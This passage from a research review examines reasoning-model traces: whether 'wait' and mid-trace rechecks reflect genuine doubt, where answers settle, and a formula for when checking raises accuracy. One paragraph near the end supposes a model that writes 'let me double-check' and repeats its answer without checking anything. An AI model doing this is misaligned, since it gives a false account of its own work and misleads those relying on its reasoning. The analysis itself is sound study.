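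Bogdan and colleagues chose material in which doubts are more likely to affect the answer. They studied 20 traces on ten problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, where a change of plan can easily decide the outcome. They considered only sentences before the point where over 98% of the continuations gave the same answer, so their result doesn't cover a "wait" that comes after the answer has settled.

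### Does writing "wait" help?

Traces that express more doubt are more often wrong. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% as the first word of a paragraph in traces that ended in a wrong answer, and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. This doesn't show that "wait" causes errors, since difficulty with the problem could lead to both.

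The same problem affects any comparison of traces with and without a change of strategy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces and found that changes of strategy partway through are rare and seldom improve accuracy. They interpret these changes as symptoms of instability. But when they triggered a change at moments of high uncertainty, accuracy reliably improved. Reconsidering can therefore be useful even if it seldom helps when models do it on their own.

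Hwang and colleagues tried the reverse by preventing the models from using the words associated with wrong answers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. It rose by one point for s1.1-32B, a model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 traces. The losses suggest that the words contribute to accuracy, but the lists also contained ordinary words such as "if" and "in", and the main ones for QwQ-32B didn't include "wait".

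### Genuine doubt and doubt without effect

Boppana and colleagues regard reconsiderations as mostly genuine. Scalena and colleagues find that models often hedge and recheck after the commitment boundary, where doing so has little or no effect on the forced answer. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because one study compares whole traces and the other compares positions within a trace.

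In an invented trace of 40 steps, the forced answer settles at step 20 and the model writes "wait" at steps 5, 12, 25 and 33. The probe starts at 50%, so the first study would put the trace in its less confident group, and all four uses of "wait" would count towards that group's higher rate, which the researchers interpret as genuine doubt. In the second study, the uses at steps 25 and 33 come after the boundary and have no effect. Both descriptions are correct, because a model can write "wait" more often on questions that are difficult for it and still keep writing it after its answer has settled.

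The studies also use different questions. Scalena and colleagues left out every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would remove most of the confident MMLU traces. They counted words that open sentences, while Gemini was told to mark only real changes of course, so it isn't surprising that the word count includes more empty doubts.

The paper's own data show that a model's answer does change before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b often favored a wrong answer, with an average probability of 69%, and later abandoned it. Traces with such an answer were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those without.

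Hwang and colleagues divide "wait" along the same lines. They find the point where the probability of the correct answer rises most, and call a "wait" before it *rethink* and one after it *recall*. A *rethink* "wait" tends to introduce an alternative, while a *recall* "wait" tends to introduce a double-check. A *rethink* "wait" was about four times as likely to be followed by a rise of more than 80 points within 384 tokens in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as in s1.1-32B. They didn't compare this with random positions before the rise, so "wait" may just be common near the rise without contributing to it. They acknowledge that their results are correlations.

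A trace can be divided this way only once it is complete, which partly determines the result. A recheck that corrects the answer counts as coming before the boundary, because the answer settles only at the correction, while a recheck that confirms the answer counts as coming after. The definition therefore excludes most rechecks that change the answer from the later text. Testing whether a late recheck could have changed the answer would require continuing the trace many times from the boundary and counting how often the answer changes.

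### What a passed check is worth

Checking can improve accuracy even when it leaves most answers unchanged. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and then checks them all. If it corrects 50 of the wrong answers and changes no others, 95% of the answers stay the same, but accuracy rises from 90% to 95%.

More generally, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that checking corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils,

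change in accuracy = e f − (1 − e) s.

If 10% of the answers are wrong at first (e = 0.1) and checking corrects half of them (f = 0.5), checking raises accuracy as long as it spoils fewer than 5.6% of the right answers. If only 2% are wrong at first, the limit falls to about 1%. Checking answers to easy questions can therefore lower accuracy even if it corrects half of the mistakes, and it always uses extra tokens.

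An answer that passes a check unchanged is also more likely to be right. In the example, 900 of the 950 unchanged answers (94.7%) are right, compared with 90% of answers before the check. A program that reads the trace could use this, as Lorup did when accepting answers that had stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues likewise caution that later text might still adjust the model's confidence.

This all depends on f being greater than zero. A model that wrote "let me double-check" and then repeated its answer without checking anything would also leave the 950 answers unchanged, along with the other 50. It would differ from a model that really checks only when the answer being checked was wrong, and Scalena and colleagues excluded nearly all the traces that ended in a wrong answer.

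A model may also miss its mistakes for the same reason it made them. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions, explain what was wrong with any that failed, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries repeated the same kind of fault. The steps were separate prompts, and outside judges had already identified the failures, so the models had more help than they get when rechecking within a trace.

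On mathematics, f is evidently above zero. In the study by Kang and colleagues, final answers contained 7–19% fewer errors than first answers, averaged over the five sets, even after subtracting the correct answers that later text made wrong. Planting errors in a model's trace can give a more direct estimate. Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested this way recovered from nearly all of the planted errors. The models could already solve those problems, so f is probably at its highest there and e, without a planted error, at its lowest.
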